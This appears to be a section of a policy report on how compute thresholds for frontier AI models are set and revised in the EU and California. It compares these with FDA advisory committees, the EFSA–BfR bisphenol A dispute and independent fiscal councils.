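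The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from the final weeks of negotiations over the AI Act, in December 2023. The original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission has since said that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.9 × 10^24 for Claude 2, so the threshold separated the leading model of the time from one of its main rivals. That makes it a reasonable way to pick out leading models, but it isn't evidence that models become dangerous at 10^25.

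It's unclear whether a technical body advised on the number. Staff at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) may have, because the JRC had supported work on the Act since 2020. The JRC describes a study of the general-purpose rules, but that study began only after the negotiators had reached their deal. The EU's Scientific Panel didn't exist until June 2026.

California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Between that bill and SB 53, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured combining training computation with other measures and didn't settle on a figure. SB 53 kept 10^26 and paired it with a revenue test for the heaviest duties. This fits the advice, but SB 1047 had already combined computation with training cost, so the report may have changed little.

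### How well the figures have tracked capability

A compute threshold can go wrong by covering too many models or by covering the wrong ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models pass each threshold:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median forecast) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

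Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 in April 2025 would have excluded about 28 of the 30 models. At the end of 2028, the same threshold would exclude only about half, so a single increase would help for a few years at most.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023) gives a reason to lower a threshold, which is that better algorithms get the same ability from less computation, and a reason to raise it, which is that society may learn to handle the risks. Regulators who want to cover only the newest and largest models have another reason to raise it, because those models keep growing.

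The two main trends are strong enough to estimate. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Carrying both trends forward from December 2023 to November 2026 gives two very different updates of 10^25:

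| Purpose of the threshold | Updated figure |
|---|---|
| Cover models as close to the frontier as in 2023 | About 6 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
| Cover models as capable as a 10^25 model was in 2023 | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP |

These figures are rough because either trend may have changed and Ho and colleagues' estimate has a wide margin of error. Still, the two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and no measurement can settle which to use. The AI Act leans towards the first purpose, because it directs the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. But its examples of reasons for an update include algorithmic improvements, which on their own would justify a lower threshold.

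The link between training computation and capability has also weakened. Developers now get large gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers and from extra training at the end. DeepSeek spent about a fifth of the training computation for its R1 model on this final stage. A threshold based on training computation entirely misses the gains from longer reasoning.

The thresholds are still useful as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training computation the best measure available for choosing which models deserve a closer look. A first filter needs less grounding than a final decision because later evaluations can correct it. How much grounding a threshold needs therefore depends on what the threshold triggers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes registration for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and a halt to those above 10^27.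 A misplaced registration threshold mostly causes paperwork, while a misplaced ban could stop harmless research or allow the model it was meant to prevent.

### The JRC study and the EU's slow revision

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC and the AI Office ran a group of 15 outside experts on general-purpose models. The group produced six studies, which the European Commission (2025) presented as scientific groundwork for applying the Act. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes one that proposed using a model's number of users as a further sign of systemic risk. That number is arguably more closely tied to harm than computation is, since a flaw in a widely used model affects more people.

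The study of the compute threshold shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, and Heim worked on both. In the study, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also wanted the regulator to review it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become.

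Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood", and that a year earlier they would probably have recommended something different. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They noted that the two main ways of estimating a model's training computation can differ by a factor of two, so a model near the threshold could fall on either side depending on the method.

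The study was less careful about separating science from policy. It concedes that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on what the regulator wants, but then recommends 10^26. That recommendation depends largely on how many models the AI Office can examine, which is a budget question. The study would have been stronger if it had given a figure for each possible purpose and let the Commission choose. It does list the questions policymakers must answer, starting with whether the aim is to spot new frontier models or to cover every model at a certain level of ability.

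The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The AI Act requires it to update the threshold when necessary, as Pinsent Masons notes. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. They can block the change but can't rewrite it. The provision on updates doesn't oblige the Commission to consult the Scientific Panel first or to answer the JRC's experts.

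So far the procedure has moved slowly:

- In January 2025 France asked for an update by 2 August of that year, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*.
- In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the classification, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported.
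- In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).
- In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

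The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, but the Commission had preferred to leave the threshold out of its wider simplification plans.

If the Commission raises the figure to 10^26, outsiders will struggle to tell why. Independent experts recommended that number on technical and practical grounds, while two governments wanted an increase to protect local companies. A published reply to the JRC study would show which argument the Commission had accepted.

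### Scoring the compute thresholds

| Check | EU, 10^25 | US order, 10^26 | SB 53, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence trail | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Partly | No | No |
| Value choice | No | No | Partly |
| Revision | Partly | No | Too early to tell |
| Effect of advice | No | No | Partly |

The EU gets a "partly" for uncertainty because its law allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer can contest the label, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. The EU also gets a "partly" for revision because the Commission has a duty to update the threshold, though it has been slow to do so. California gets a "partly" for its value choice because SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't connect that definition to the 10^26 threshold or state what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable.

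Even a well-grounded threshold would depend on honest reporting. In November 2026, the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Ozone thresholds score better than AI thresholds, but this may not be because a separate body studied ozone first. Ozone researchers also had decades of health data, and EPA had to defend its choices in court. Negotiators in Brussels had only weeks, and the technology was changing as they talked, so even an excellent technical unit might have told them only that nobody knew where to set the threshold.

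### How often the FDA follows its committees

Drug regulation provides many more decisions to study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Zhang, Schwartz and Ross compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's subsequent actions in 376 cases. The agency departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of them. In about three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than the committee, for example by refusing a product that the committee had supported.

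A later study by Daval and colleagues (2023), *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found the opposite pattern, looking only at prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that received a favourable vote, but also about a third of those that received an unfavourable one. The two studies covered different products and questions, which probably explains much of the contrast. Someone could portray the agency as too strict or too lax by citing only one of them.

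Neither study shows whether the committees improved the decisions. If a committee and its agency judged independently and were each right 87.4% of the time, they would agree in 78% of yes-or-no cases. They would also agree in 78% of cases if the agency copied the committee 56% of the time and tossed a coin for the rest, but the quality of the decisions would be very different.

The FDA and its advisory committees don't judge drugs independently of each other. FDA staff choose most of the committee's questions and prepare its briefing documents. Both also rely on the manufacturer's trials, so a flaw in those trials can mislead both. In 1999 a committee supported the painkiller Vioxx and the FDA approved it, but the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

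Disagreement is no better as a measure of quality. In 2020 no member of an FDA advisory committee accepted the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following year on different grounds, its effect on protein deposits in the brain. To judge who was right, researchers need evidence from outside the process, such as later trials or safety records. For AI, the equivalent evidence is what users manage to do with a model in the months after its release.

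### Bisphenol A: two independent institutes, 1,000-fold apart

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical that manufacturers have used in plastics and in the lining of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. In April 2023 the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, set a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed 200 nanograms, 1,000 times as much.

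Both institutes assess risks and leave the decisions to others, and the law protects their scientific independence. They also had access to the same published research.

EFSA reached its figure in three steps:

1. It started with a mouse study in which BPA increased the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. From this study it calculated a reference dose of about 530 nanograms per kilogram a day.
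2. It converted the mouse dose into a human one. Mice clear BPA from their blood much faster than people do, so EFSA divided by about 65, which gave 8.2 nanograms.
3. It divided by 50 to allow for differences between species, differences between people, and the chance that other harms begin at even lower doses. The result was 0.16, which it rounded to 0.2.

The BfR disagreed with several of these choices. Its main objection was that, although more Th17 cells might lead to disease, the mouse study hadn't shown that the animals became ill, and it thought the link to human disease was too weak. It based its own figure on sperm damage in rodents, which it considered a clear harm. It also questioned the conversion from mice to people, gave more weight to some older studies than EFSA's method allowed, and combined the uncertainties as probabilities instead of multiplying fixed safety factors.

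The dispute over the immune cells is partly about how cautious to be. An assessor who waits for proof of disease may act too late, while one who treats every biological change as harmful may restrict safe products. This choice falls between science and policy, in the category the Red Book called risk assessment policy.

AI testers face the same choice. A high score on a biology quiz, like a raised cell count, could lead to harm but isn't harm itself. A successful uplift trial is closer to actual harm. Two independent AI units could therefore recommend very different thresholds for the same model if one relied on quizzes and the other on trials.

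In 2015, EFSA set a temporary limit of 4,000 nanograms, 20,000 times its 2023 limit. EFSA was equally separate from the decision-makers in both years, and the limit changed because of new studies and a new method.

Independence from the decision-maker can remove one motive for distorting the result, but it doesn't resolve honest disagreements about method. Two independent units can therefore reach different answers, and both may be wrong. A council that receives a single number from one unit may not realise how different another unit's number would have been.

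The procedure still worked well in one respect, because readers can find each step at which EFSA and the BfR disagreed. EU food law requires EFSA and a national body that disagree to resolve the dispute or publish a joint document explaining it, and the two bodies published the document. The Commission followed EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong knows which assumptions to challenge, whereas a critic of the 10^25 FLOP threshold does not. An AI law could require the same kind of document whenever two official testers disagree.

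### Studies that compare different structures

Few researchers have compared separated and combined bodies directly. The Red Book committee did so for US regulators and found that neither was clearly better, but it had little data. The best comparisons come from economics, where researchers can check forecasts against outcomes.

In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes. The forecasts tended to be too optimistic, by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile largely avoided this problem. Its finance ministry had to use estimates of long-run growth and copper prices from two panels of outside experts, while the government still chose the budget target. This arrangement is very close to separating analysis from decision-making,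 and it seems to have worked, though this is evidence from only one country.

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma et al., 2019) compared European countries with and without an official budget watchdog. Forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries that had one. But governments that create watchdogs may already care more about honest budgets and might have forecast well without one.

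Research on central banks shows how serious this problem can be. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Adam Posen replied in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a strong financial industry, which dislikes inflation, could explain both the independence and the low inflation. He found no clear effect of legal independence on inflation once he accounted for this political support.

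AI technical units raise the same difficulty. A country with strong political will to control AI risks will probably give its unit more money, better staff and stronger legal protection, and its ministers will be more willing to adopt strict thresholds. Strong units and strict thresholds would then occur together even if the units had no effect on the thresholds. Weak political support can have the opposite effect, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council's retreat from supervising individual companies suggests.

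### What would count as evidence in AI

In principle, a government could test the effect of separation by randomly assigning half of new models to a separate unit and half to testers inside the deciding agency, then checking later whose findings had held up. Suppose the separate unit's findings hold up for 80% of models and the internal testers' for 60%. The study would need roughly 80 models in each group to detect that difference reliably, which would take about eight years at 20 releases a year.

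Having both teams test every model would be faster, because each model would then provide a direct comparison of the teams. The teams should write down their probabilities before seeing each other's work. If they agreed too often for the council to learn much from comparing them, it would at least have a second opinion.

Some evidence would support separation even without an experiment:

- The separate unit's estimates turn out more accurate than those of developers or internal testers, especially when the truth was commercially or politically inconvenient.
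- A council changes a threshold after publishing the unit's evidence, and the change goes against the council's known interests.
- Outside readers score thresholds higher on the five checks when a separate unit studied them first, without knowing which ones those were.
- The unit's findings stay much the same when a new government takes office, even if the council's choices change.

Other results would count against it:

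- Separate units are no more accurate, or their reports regularly arrive after the decision.
- Councils keep asking for advice and make the same decisions they would have made anyway.
- Units with the same degree of independence disagree as widely as EFSA and the BfR, and councils simply follow whichever one suits them.
- Combined bodies do just as well once the law makes them publish their evidence and reasons.

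The last result would be the most useful, because publication and separation usually occur together. California could help distinguish their effects, because a government department, rather than an independent unit, reviews SB 53's definitions each year. If those reviews explained the evidence and the Legislature responded to them, the state might get a well-grounded threshold without creating a separate body.

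In the one suggestive case from AI so far, AISI's simulations revealed a tendency in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed. The result came out after the release, so nobody can tell whether better evidence would have changed the decision.
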